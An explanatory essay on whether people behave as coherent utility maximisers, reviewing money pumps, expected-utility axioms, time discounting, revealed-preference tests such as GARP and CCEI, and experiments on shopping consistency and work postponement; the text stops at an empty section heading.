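# Are Humans Coherent Utility Maximisers, Mixtures of Competing Goals, or Imitators of High-Status People?

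## What it means to maximise utility, and the two rival accounts

Economists usually describe a person as one agent with a stable ranking of outcomes, who chooses the highest-ranked outcome available. Much of the theory of consumer demand, saving, insurance and artificial agents rests on that description. One rival account describes a person as a collection of subagents with their own goals, some concerned with tonight and others with the next thirty years. The other says that a person largely copies the people whom others admire, and wants their approval. It is hard to choose among these three accounts because "people maximise utility" can mean several things, and on one reading no behaviour could count as evidence against it.

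### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a comparison between options. Someone prefers tea to coffee if she thinks tea is the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on such comparisons. Completeness means that, for any two options, she either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, she ranks C at least as high as A.

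How hard it is to have complete preferences depends on what a preference is. Many economists infer preferences from choices, a method they call revealed preference. Someone who has to choose always chooses something, so by this method her preferences are automatically complete. If a preference is a judgement, it is easy to imagine gaps in a person's preferences. Many thoughtful people have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Some theorists model such gaps as disagreement within a committee of subagents.

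A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that one option gets a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. If they are, one can rank the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and number the places. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so preferences that match a set of numbers must also be complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as scores of 1, 50 and 900.

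No utility function can represent preferences that violate transitivity. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts: (A) a full professorship at $5,000, (B) an associate professorship at $5,500 and (C) an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers his salary only a little. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply u(A) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself.

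The dean can also make money from the academic. The academic starts with A and pays $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many take it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that the argument works only if the options can be combined with money and every preferred swap is worth some payment, whatever has happened before. Foresight is a more serious obstacle. An academic who knows that exactly three offers are coming can reason backwards. Once he held B, he would pay to get A back, so giving up C would leave him with A and $60 in fees. He prefers C with $20 in fees, so he stops there, with a contract he likes better than his first one. Gustafsson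 grants that foresight defeats the simple pump, and constructs others meant to work against agents who look ahead.

The fact that people are rarely money-pumped is only weak evidence that their preferences are free of cycles. One reader of Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked why nobody there had got rich by money-pumping others, and suggested that most people ignore clever-looking bets because they suspect a trick.

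### Risk and delay

When options are risky, ranking the outcomes is not enough, because a person has to weigh how much better one prize is than another against how likely she is to get it. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when preferences over lotteries amount to such a weighing, by adding two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity means that if she ranks B between A and C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change her preference between them. Their theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. These utilities measure how much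 better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Suppose she ranks holidays in Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

For rewards at different dates the standard model adds exponential discounting, in which each unit of delay shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion. Crawford (2014), in *Now or Later?*, uses a choice between 10 units of utility at one date and 15 units a week later. Suppose each week of delay multiplies value by 0.9. Four weeks before the earlier date, the two rewards are worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 and 15 × 0.9⁵ = 8.86, so she plans to wait for the larger one. When the earlier date arrives they are worth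 10 and 13.5, and she still waits. The passing weeks multiply both values by the same amount, so the ratio between them stays at 1.35 and the plan survives. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that only exponential discounting guarantees this, as Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, recounts. (Not discounting at all is the special case where the factor is 1.)

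People's answers often don't fit the pattern. Crawford describes an experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman in which subjects picked from 24 films, some lowbrow and some highbrow. When choosing for the same night, 66% picked a lowbrow film, compared with 37% for the following Tuesday and 29% for the Tuesday after that. Economists often model such impatience about the near future with hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones.

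Callender argues that this pattern alone is not time inconsistency. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $120 in a week, but says she would wait the extra week if both payments were a year further off. She has stated two preferences on one day and has changed neither. She is inconsistent only if she takes the $100 when the year is up. Few experimenters bring their subjects back to find out. In the studies that did, Callender notes, many of the people who switched had not shown this pattern in the first place. She might also switch for an innocent reason, such as something about the later date itself coming to matter to her.

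### Computing, choosing as if, and ought

Nothing so far describes people's mental processes. The claim that people maximise utility can mean that they compute utilities, that they choose as if they did, or that they ought to choose that way. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily refute the other two.

The psychological claim is that people have something like degrees of desire and work out which option scores highest. Thoma's *Decision Theory* calls an interpretation of utility "realist" if it treats utility as a real mental quantity, and "constructivist" if it treats utility as only a convenient summary of preferences. A constructivist needs only the as-if claim, in the sense that a cyclist leans into a bend at about the angle an engineer would calculate, without calculating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the utilities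 derived from a person's choices need not match her actual desires, though it counts a match as the likeliest explanation when she does choose as if maximising utility. Choices might also come to fit this pattern without any calculation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that agents with cyclic preferences that others can exploit lose out in competition, so the survivors look like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way.

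The money pump argument is about what people ought to do. It is meant to show that cyclical preferences are a mistake, however common they are. The claim that people ought to maximise expected utility also doesn't imply that they should calculate it. Thoma observes that expected utility could be the right standard for judging a decision and still be bad advice to the person deciding, if most people do better with rules of thumb.

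Exponential discounting shows how easily the claims are confused. Paul Samuelson and Frank Ramsey, who introduced discounting at a constant rate, both declined to say that people should discount that way. But after Strotz's proof, economists came to treat it as the only rational way.

Choice experiments mostly test the as-if claim, and the best-known counterexample comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version there are 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, with the other tickets paying nothing. The second pair is the first pair with $2,400 taken off the same 66 tickets on both sides, so by independence the preference should not flip. No assignment of utilities to the sums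 of money fits both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that typical people do not conform to expected utility theory.

### When the as-if claim is empty

A defender of utility maximisation can explain away the Allais choices by redescribing the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse experience than simply winning nothing, so perhaps these are different outcomes with different utilities. If so, the choices no longer conflict. But this defence creates a problem, because the same move can also make cyclic preferences consistent. Thoma shows that one can split an option in two according to the alternative it is compared with. In the academic's case, let A₁ be the full professorship when the alternative is B, and A₂ the full professorship when the alternative is C. He then prefers A₁ to B, B to C, and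 C to A₂, which is a consistent ranking.

Anyone can be described as a utility maximiser if utility can depend on the whole history of her behaviour. We can assign 1 to the history she actually produces and 0 to every other, and she will always maximise this function, even if she trades in circles. But we can write the function down only after watching her, so it doesn't help us predict what she will do or rule out any behaviour.

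What is needed is a limit on how finely one may cut up outcomes, and Thoma compares three proposals:

- John Broome would separate two outcomes only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other.
- Philip Pettit would separate them only if they differ in some quality that the person cares about, where her caring has to be more than the preference it is meant to explain.
- James Dreier would separate them whenever there are circumstances in which she actually prefers one to the other.

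Dreier's rule allows the finest distinctions between outcomes, so it leaves the theory with the least content. Broome's rule can leave it with more, but applying that rule requires a prior judgement about what is rational, which an experimenter cannot infer from the data.

Experimenters use a cruder notion of utility. They fix the options in advance (quantities of goods, sums of money, dates of payment) and assume that utility depends only on these and stays the same throughout the study. Under these assumptions, a set of choices can be inconsistent with maximising utility. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) tests for this in choices made on a budget. A person who fails the test may be inconsistent, but she may instead have cared about something the experimenter left out.

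A consistency test can show that some utility function fits a person's choices without showing what the person wants, because choices depend on beliefs as well as goals. A man who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food or may think the place is shut. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs.

Sotala accepts that some hugely complicated utility function could model any human being, and asks which model is the most useful. A commenter replied that very simple utility functions already work well, for example in predicting that people buy less when a price rises. Usefulness seems the right test. The claim that people act as if they maximise utility is useful where a simple, stable function predicts their choices better than a rival model of similar simplicity.

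### The two rivals

On the subagent account, each part of a person may have consistent preferences even if the whole person does not. Suppose three parts of our academic decide by majority vote. One ranks the contracts A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; the last ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so three transitive rankings produce his cycle. Economists more often divide a person by time horizon. Crawford describes a game between a present self and future selves, in which the present self makes plans that a later self has its own reasons to drop.

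The imitation account concerns where goals come from. A person copies the people whom others watch and defer to (a tendency known as prestige bias) and keeps doing whatever earns approval. Her behaviour may be quite consistent while her role models and audience stay the same, but her goals change when those change.

Evidence for either account has to distinguish it from the standard one and from plain error. For subagents organised by time horizon, the telling evidence is a preference that reverses merely because time has passed, especially in someone who foresees the reversal and gives something up to prevent it. A time-consistent person with nothing to learn has no use for a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalises her own later choices. Yet Crawford cites evidence that shoppers tend to buy tempting goods in small packages and forgo the discount on large ones. The lapses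 also lean one way, whereas careless mistakes should fall in both directions. People announce that they will give up smoking next month, but hardly anyone announces a plan to smoke more next year. Neither the use of commitment devices nor the one-sided pattern is conclusive, because a systematic miscalculation can also lean one way, and someone who knows that she is careless may also restrict her own choices. The absence of commitment proves even less, since a person who does not foresee her lapses has no reason to guard against them.

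Imitation is harder to isolate because a utility maximiser also copies successful people when they know something useful. An experimenter therefore has to hold information and material rewards fixed and vary only the status of the person participants can copy, or who is watching them. If choices still change, information cannot be the reason. Random error cannot be either, because it would not consistently shift choices towards those of high-status people. A defender of the standard account can reply that status is one more thing people want and add it to the utility function. This is reasonable if people trade status against money at a steady rate across settings. If the rate has to be reset for every audience, the function again only describes behaviour after the fact.

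A person could be both a mixture of competing goals and an imitator of high-status people. One subagent might want approval, or the subagent that plans for old age might have picked up its goals from an admired teacher. Researchers therefore cannot learn where a goal came from by varying only the delay in an experiment, or how many subagents are competing by varying only the audience.

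## Testing consistency in household budgets and supermarket purchases

A shopper who buys one basket of food when she could have afforded another has chosen the first over the second. If she later buys the second when the first is cheaper, no stable utility function explains both purchases. Economists have looked for such contradictions since the 1960s, in experiments and in shopping records. People generally score well on these tests, but a good score is hard to interpret because random choices and simple habits can also score fairly well.

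### How two baskets contradict each other

Suppose a shop sells only meat and vegetables. In the first month meat costs 2 a kilo and vegetables cost 1, and a shopper spends 10 on 4 kilos of meat and 2 of vegetables. In the second month the prices are the other way round, and she spends 10 on 2 kilos of meat and 4 of vegetables. Either basket would have cost only 8 in the month when she bought the other. In the first month, then, she could have taken the second basket and spent the remaining 2 on extra food, so she must prefer the first basket. By the same reasoning, her purchase in the second month implies that she prefers the second. (She has bought more of each good when it was dear.)

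The reasoning assumes that she prefers more food to less. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because someone who is indifferent between all baskets can buy anything without contradicting herself (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*).

GARP also rules out contradictions that run through a chain of purchases. Suppose she bought basket A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and so on down to Z. GARP then requires that she never bought Z at prices that made A strictly cheaper. A utility maximiser always passes this test, because failing it would require A to have more utility than itself. No utility function fits the academic's cycle of contracts for the same reason.

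The converse, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, is more surprising. Any finite set of budget choices that satisfies GARP fits some continuous utility function that increases with the quantity of each good. Such a set of choices therefore passes GARP if and only if the person acted as if they were maximising a function of this kind.

The proof shows how to build the function. A second shopper faces the same prices but buys 2 kilos of meat and 6 of vegetables in the first month, and 6 of meat and 2 of vegetables in the second. Each basket costs 10 when she buys it and would have cost 14 in the other month, so she passes the test. We can value every basket at the lower of its costs in the two months. In either month, she cannot afford a basket worth more than 10 on this measure, and the one she buys is worth exactly 10, so she picks a basket with the highest value she can afford.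 Afriat's general construction is much the same, with a suitable weight and starting level for each purchase. Many other functions would fit her two purchases equally well.

A single contradiction is enough to fail GARP, so Afriat proposed a graded score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To compute it, we shrink all of a person's budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. At 90% of her budget, our first shopper has 9 to spend in each month, and the basket she turned down still costs less than that, so the contradiction remains. At 80% she has 8, which is exactly what that basket costs. She might then be indifferent between the two baskets, so her CCEI is 0.8. Someone who passes GARP scores 1.

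Another score, the money pump index, measures how much a trader could make from a contradiction, as in the example of the dean and his academic. The trader buys each basket in the month when it costs 8 and sells it to the shopper in the month when she paid 10 for it. He makes 4 on the two baskets from sales of 20, so the index is 0.2.

Neither number means much without a benchmark. If prices never changed and only the shopper's income did, her smaller budgets would lie inside her larger ones, and she would score 1 whatever she bought. Researchers therefore simulate shoppers who face the same budgets and choose at random. *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) made this comparison using two years of packaged food and drink purchases by 977 households in Denver. Removing every contradiction from a household's record meant discarding revealed preferences worth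 0.16% of its spending on average, compared with 0.45% for random choosers. The average household ranked at the 73rd percentile for consistency among random choosers with its budgets.

### Twenty-five choices and a household's wealth

Experimenters can choose budgets that cross often, which makes it easier for people to contradict themselves. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this with 1,182 Dutch adults recruited at random from a nationally representative panel. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times by clicking on a line that showed the available combinations. The slope of the line, which set the relative price of the two accounts, varied from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of its two accounts, with equal chances, and paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

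The mean CCEI was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions in a person's choices. Scores varied a good deal. The average was 3.3 percentage points lower for low-income people than for high-income people, and 5.1 points lower for the old than for the young.

Someone can get a perfect score while making poor choices. If she puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, she maximises the number of points in that account and scores 1. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so when the first is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by putting everything in the second. Economists call such a choice dominated. Choi and colleagues counted these choices as errors by adding a mirror image of each real choice, with the prices and amounts swapped between the accounts, and scoring all 50 together. If someone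 puts fewer points in the cheaper account, her choice then contradicts its mirror image. The two months in the meat and vegetable example are mirror images in the same way. The mean score fell to 0.733 on this stricter measure.

Choi and colleagues then compared household wealth, excluding pensions, with the score of whoever handled the household's finances. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, those with a score one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The main estimate, 18 percent, comes from 517 households and has a wide margin of error, though chance alone would rarely produce an association that strong.

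Consistent people may differ in some other way that makes them richer. When Choi and colleagues controlled for past income, risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan, the association between consistency and wealth hardly changed. Controlling for results on a short test of the ability to resist tempting wrong answers weakened it somewhat. They conclude that the score measures a decision-making skill that people also use outside the experiment. The data cannot rule out that managing money instead makes people better at tasks like this one. The stricter score, which also penalises dominated choices, added no information about wealth beyond the ordinary score.

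### The same shoppers in an experiment and at the till

If consistency is a general skill, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also do so in a supermarket. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared consistency in the two settings for 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases for 24 months in a row. They then invited these customers to an experiment in a nearby store, with 22 choices between two accounts much like those in the Dutch study.

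| | Risk task | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Mean CCEI of simulated random choosers | 0.635 | 0.847 |
| People with no contradictions at all | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Approximate maximisers | 77% | 23% |

The two averages are almost identical, but the supermarket average is weaker evidence of consistency, because random choices score much higher on the supermarket budgets. A customer's score in the experiment also did not predict her score in the shop (the rank correlation was −0.011). Three other indices gave much the same result.

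The shares in the last row come from a permutation test that the economist Laurens Cherchye and three colleagues proposed. The test keeps a person's budgets the same but shuffles how she divided them. Our first shopper spent 80% of her budget on meat when it was expensive and 20% when it was cheap. If we swap those shares, she buys 1 kilo of meat and 8 of vegetables in the first month, and 8 of meat and 1 of vegetables in the second. She could not have afforded either basket in the other month, so the shuffled record scores 1. Her actual record scores 0.8, so she would have been more consistent if she had swapped the two divisions.

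Purchases from 24 months can be put in an enormous number of orders, so Chen and colleagues drew up to 10,000 shuffles for each person and counted how many scored higher than her real record. If fewer than 5% did, they classed her as an approximate utility maximiser. This test is harder to pass than a comparison with purely random choice, because shuffling preserves her general liking for meat or vegetables but removes any connection between her purchases and the prices of the month.

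A customer may fail without choosing at random, because her budgets crossed too rarely for consistent choices to stand out from shuffled ones. A second experiment, with 302 other customers, suggests this is part of the explanation. When they divided money between ham and tomatoes on a screen, only 44% passed, compared with 86% of the same people in the risk task. Random choices also scored higher on the food budgets. So some of the gap between 77% and 23% probably comes from the goods and the budgets rather than from how carefully people chose.

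Prices in a shop are also harder to measure than prices on a screen. Chen and colleagues calculated each customer's meat price from the items she bought that month, so a customer who switched from cheap cuts to expensive ones seemed to face a higher price when she had actually chosen better meat. They repeated the comparison using only pork and leafy vegetables, and the shop scores were still unrelated to the experiment scores.

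### Is consistency a trait?

A correlation near zero would also be unsurprising if the scores were mostly noise. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined eight datasets, some their own and some from earlier studies, covering more than 1,600 participants. They estimated what share of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between people. By the usual standards, a share below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Comparing one half of each person's choices with the other half gave a share of 0.503 for the Dutch data. In four other published datasets, the share was between 0.18 and 0.48. When they retested some of their own participants about five months later, it was 0.511.

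Nitsch and colleagues let participants revise a random selection of their choices, which gave them a chance to correct careless clicks, but neither consistency nor reliability improved. They attribute the low reliability to a lack of real differences between people. Most people are quite consistent, so small fluctuations are enough to change their ranking. The population average even predicted a person's next score better than her own previous score did. The scores are therefore a poor way to identify which people are more rational. But the result somewhat supports the theory of utility maximisation, since it means that most people's choices in these tasks are close to those that would maximise some utility function.

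Low reliability does not explain the link with wealth, because noise in a score usually weakens its association with other things. It also does not fully explain the lack of a link between the experimental and supermarket scores. Suppose half the variation in the experimental scores is real. The supermarket scores are noisier, since the same customers' scores in different years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19. If both scores reflected the same trait, they should still have a correlation of about 0.27, which would be clear in a sample of 1,055. A weak link could exist but be undetectable because of the noise.

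In the second Chinese experiment, consistency scores did correlate across tasks, at 0.41 between dividing money across two risky accounts and dividing it with a stranger, and at 0.31 between the risk task and the food task. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills, some for solving unfamiliar puzzles and some for routine shopping. Customers who came to the shop more often had higher scores. The scores in the experiment may also have correlated because participants handled similar-looking screens in similar ways.

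### Passing by rule of thumb

Many simple spending rules pass GARP. In our example, a shopper who spends half her money on each good buys 2.5 kilos of meat and 5 of vegetables in the first month, and the reverse in the second. Each basket would cost 12.5 in the other month, which is more than she spends, so her choices are consistent. Her purchases maximise the quantity of meat multiplied by the quantity of vegetables, even though she only splits her money equally and never calculates that product.

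There is some evidence that people in experiments do this. Chen and colleagues found that 26% of participants consistently chose options near the middle of the screen in rounds where the two prices were similar. Of those who did so in the risk task, 45% also did so when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20% of the others. A habit of picking the middle seems a simpler explanation for this than a taste for safety that happens to go with a taste for equal shares. Chen and colleagues also cite *As If*, a 2024 working paper by Geoffroy de Clippel, Ryan Oprea and Kareen Rozen, which found that people whose choices fit utility maximisation often rely on rules that mimic it.

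A defender of the as-if claim can accept all this. The cyclist doesn't calculate her angle either, and if a rule produces the same choices as a utility function, economists may use the function to predict them. But a person who picks the middle option will go on picking it when the experimenter rearranges the screen, even if her money now buys something quite different. A utility function estimated from the first screen would give the wrong prediction for the second. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that people may adopt simple rules because a task is complicated, and that the preferences we infer from their choices may then not be their true ones.

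### Why sensible people fail

Contradictory purchases need not be mistakes. A family that eats stew in winter and salad in spring may violate GARP over the year while choosing consistently within each month. To check for this, Chen and colleagues scored the consistency of each customer's spring and autumn purchases, first separately and then together. Pooling two seasons lowers the score even if tastes stay the same, because more purchases can contradict each other, so they compared the drop with the one from pooling two random sets of months. The score fell by 0.012 for the seasons and 0.009 for the random sets. Customers did buy more vegetables in spring, but on this measure the seasons account for only a small part of their inconsistency. Purchases at mealtimes and at other times of day also differed slightly more than chance would predict.

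One way to keep tastes from changing is to observe each person only once. Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017), in *Testing consumer theory*, used a fundraising letter that the Bavarian State Opera sent to more than 25,000 people. Each recipient got one of five offers at random. Under one offer, a wealthy donor would add 50 cents to every euro given; under another, he would add €20 to any gift. The first offer raises more for the project when the gift is above €40, and the second raises more when it is below. If people have stable preferences, at least as many should give €40 or more under the first offer as under the second. Thirteen of 14 such predictions held, and the behaviour of at least 80% of donors was compatible with GARP. Because nobody makes two choices, this design can show that a group behaves as a group of maximisers would, but not whether any one person's choices are inconsistent.

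Some contradictions seem to be plain errors. In the Chinese risk task, the mean score rose from 0.967 in the first 11 rounds to 0.981 in the last 11, as expected if people were learning the task. In *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*, Chung, Doren and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce errors with drugs. They gave 160 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one of three substances that affect attention: reboxetine (which boosts noradrenaline), methylphenidate (Ritalin) or nicotine. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received what. The volunteers then made 20 choices, each from 11 lotteries on a budget line.

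Reboxetine improved several measures of consistency, while the other drugs had weaker effects in the same direction. It lowered the rate of dominated choices by about 1.5 percentage points, or by more than 3 after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Eye-tracking showed that people on reboxetine looked sooner and for longer at the lotteries worth considering. Chung and colleagues found no sign that the drug changed anyone's taste for risk. This suggests that the volunteers pursued the same goals more accurately, as one would expect if inattention, rather than competing goals, caused the contradictions. The evidence is only suggestive because Chung and colleagues did not fix a complete list of measures in advance and had not planned the gaze analysis.

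### When the shopper is several people

A household's shopping record often combines the choices of two or more adults, so it is a rough test of what happens when agents with different goals share a budget. Dean and Martin found that in Denver, households with a single head were less consistent, relative to random choice, than those with several, by an amount equal to 0.11% of spending. This is the opposite of what one would expect if couples' differing goals made their choices less consistent. The number of people who did the shopping made no detectable difference. Perhaps couples catch each other's mistakes, or perhaps people who live alone differ in some way that the data do not show.

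Yet pooling different people's choices can produce a lot of inconsistency. Dean and Martin took 30 employed people under 40 who lived alone and treated their 720 monthly records as the purchases of one shopper. Individually, these people were about as consistent as everyone else, but their combined record contained contradictions worth almost 12% of spending, compared with about 8% for a pool of random choosers. When Dean and Martin pooled the 15 women and the 15 men separately, only the women's combined record was more consistent than most random ones.

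The difference between the couples and the pool bears on the subagent account. Two people who always give the same weight to each other's wishes jointly maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, so their shopping passes GARP as easily as one person's. Contradictions appear when people with different tastes take turns choosing, or when the balance of power between them shifts. The same should be true of subagents within a person. A high score therefore counts against subagents who want very different things and often take control from one another, at least in choices about food and small gambles. A person whose subagents have reached a stable compromise could still score highly. So could someone whose subagents disagree only about when to enjoy something, because monthly totals hide any struggle within the month and the experiments involve no choice between sooner and later.

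## Students who postponed work they had scheduled a week earlier

Three economists asked students at Berkeley to schedule work a week in advance, then let them choose again on the day. The students chose to do about 9% less work than they had scheduled. To detect this kind of change of mind, an experimenter has to ask people about the same dates twice, once in advance and once when the first date arrives. A shopping record may not reveal it, since someone who plans on Sunday to start a diet on Monday, and on Monday puts it off until Tuesday, can still make perfectly consistent purchases.

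### Why a plan can come undone

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who makes the best possible spending plan today will still follow it later if nothing unexpected happens. He concluded that she generally will not, because she discounts things that are far in the future. For example, Strotz might place a high value on drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday or because the date is near. The birthday is the same reason whenever he considers the plan, but the nearness of the date changes as time passes.

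Suppose that in 1956 someone plans how to divide her savings between spending in 1957 and 1958. If she gives 1957 more weight relative to 1958 once 1957 arrives, she will spend more that year than she planned.

Exponential discounting rules this out, but psychologists often use a hyperbolic formula instead:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of a reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1 per day, a reward of 50 today is worth 50, while 100 in three days is worth 100/4 = 25, so she takes the 50. If both rewards are ten days further off, they are worth 50/11 = 4.5 and 100/14 = 7.1, and she prefers the 100. Her preference flips two days before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 16.7. This happens because the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the eleventh cuts the remaining value by only about 8%.

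Such reversals don't require sophisticated reasoning. According to Picoeconomics, the website of the psychiatrist George Ainslie, experimenters first demonstrated them in pigeons. Some of the birds also learned a response that committed them to the larger reward before the smaller one was nearly available.

Economists more often use a quasi-hyperbolic formula, also known as beta-delta discounting:

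U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The δ term is ordinary exponential discounting, and β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same additional proportion. With β = 0.4 and δ = 1, a reward of 100 in three days is worth 40, so a person would choose 50 today instead. If both rewards are delayed, they are worth 40 and 20, so the person would choose the larger one. In this formula, the preference reverses only when the smaller reward is immediate. When β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, so an estimate of β measures how present-biased someone is.

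Strotz thought a person who foresees that her preferences will flip can either use a commitment device or choose the best plan that she will actually follow. He had his own salary paid over twelve months rather than nine, although this meant losing interest he could have used. He thought people would use such devices much more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. He also supposed that most people start life overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. If so, even a person whose plans never change may have learned her patience from other people.

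### Seven weeks of Greek letters and Tetris

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested for reversals with 102 subjects at the University of California, Berkeley. The experiment lasted seven weeks and involved two dull jobs. Subjects transcribed rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, and completed rows in a simple version of Tetris. Each task was one row of Greek or four rows of Tetris, and took a little under a minute.

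In week 1, subjects used sliders to divide each job between week 2 and week 3. They did this at five exchange rates, so putting off a task sometimes meant more work in total and sometimes less. In week 2 they made the same ten decisions again, without seeing their earlier answers, but now the first batch of work was due that day. The computer then picked one of the 20 decisions, with a 90% chance of picking one from week 2, and the subject had to carry it out.

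Everyone who finished the work got $100 in week 7, however they had divided it, and those who didn't finish got only $10. So a subject's schedule affected when she worked but not when she was paid. Every week began with ten compulsory tasks of each type, which gave subjects a feel for the work before each decision and stopped them from skipping a week by moving all their tasks to the other week.

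Ninety people finished the study. Augenblick and colleagues excluded nine who, in at least one week, gave the same answer at every exchange rate, and one whose data were lost to a computer error. On average, the remaining 80 scheduled 26.59 tasks for week 2 when they decided in advance and 24.12 when they decided on the day, so they postponed about two and a half tasks, or 9.3% of the plan.

To estimate β, Augenblick and colleagues also needed to know how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as the number of tasks in a day grows, which they inferred from how subjects responded to the exchange rates. They estimated that the unpleasantness of doing e tasks in a day is proportional to (e + 10)^1.589, where the 10 stands for the compulsory tasks. The estimated β was 0.900 for Greek, 0.877 for Tetris and 0.888 for the two combined, while δ was almost exactly 1. Suppose someone with the combined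 β of 0.888 has 50 tasks to divide between two weeks at an even exchange rate. In advance, she schedules 25 for each week. When the first work day arrives, next week's work counts for only 0.888 as much as today's, so she does about 21.5 tasks and leaves 28.5 for next week.

Subjects varied a lot around these averages. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that 56% were present-biased about work, while 29% tended to bring work forward. The effect was also weaker in a second round, held in weeks 4 to 6. Including those decisions reduces the average drop from 9% to 6%, which implies that subjects in the second round postponed an average of only about 0.7 tasks.

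### Other reasons to postpone

Some students may have cut their workload because they were running out of time before the midnight deadline, but probably not many. On average, subjects made their decisions with about eight hours left, and only eight of the 80 had less than two hours.

Subjects did less work than planned at all five exchange rates, which counts against another possible explanation, that the tasks turned out to be harder than people remembered. Augenblick and colleagues argue that this would have changed how sharply subjects responded to the rates, so that they did more than planned at some and less at others. Random error alone doesn't explain the postponement either, since a subject who postponed work in one decision in the first round was 58% more likely than others to postpone it in the matching decision in the second.

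Another worry is that subjects could make themselves look industrious in week 1 with little risk of having to do the work. Each advance decision had only a 1% chance of being carried out, compared with 9% for each decision on the day. A later experiment by Reddinger, described below, addresses this worry fairly well. In its standard version, advance and same-day decisions were equally likely to count, and the estimated β was 0.895.

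### Who wanted to be held to the plan

In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues offered their subjects a commitment device. Subjects could leave the odds as they were, or reverse them so that the computer would pick one of their advance decisions with probability 90%. When both options were free, 47 of the 80 subjects (59%) chose commitment. But only 9% would pay 25 cents for commitment, and only 10% would pay 25 cents to keep their flexibility.

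The 59% figure is weak evidence on its own, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven if everyone were indifferent and tossed a coin. The better evidence is who chose commitment. Those who took it had postponed 3.58 tasks on average in the first round, compared with 0.89 for those who turned it down. The estimated β was 0.835 for the first group and 0.965 for the second, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. People who had merely misjudged the work, or who expected surprises, would have had reason to keep their options open. The link between present bias and commitment is not very robust, however, because simply classifying subjects as present-biased or not from their first-round choices did not predict who would commit.

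People may have refused to pay because they didn't care much about their plans, or because too little work was at stake. The 3.58 tasks amount to only about three minutes of work, and doing them this week rather than next might not be worth 25 cents to anyone. Augenblick and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from the prices, partly because their method may have been too crude to pick up small differences in value.

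### Why money gives a different answer

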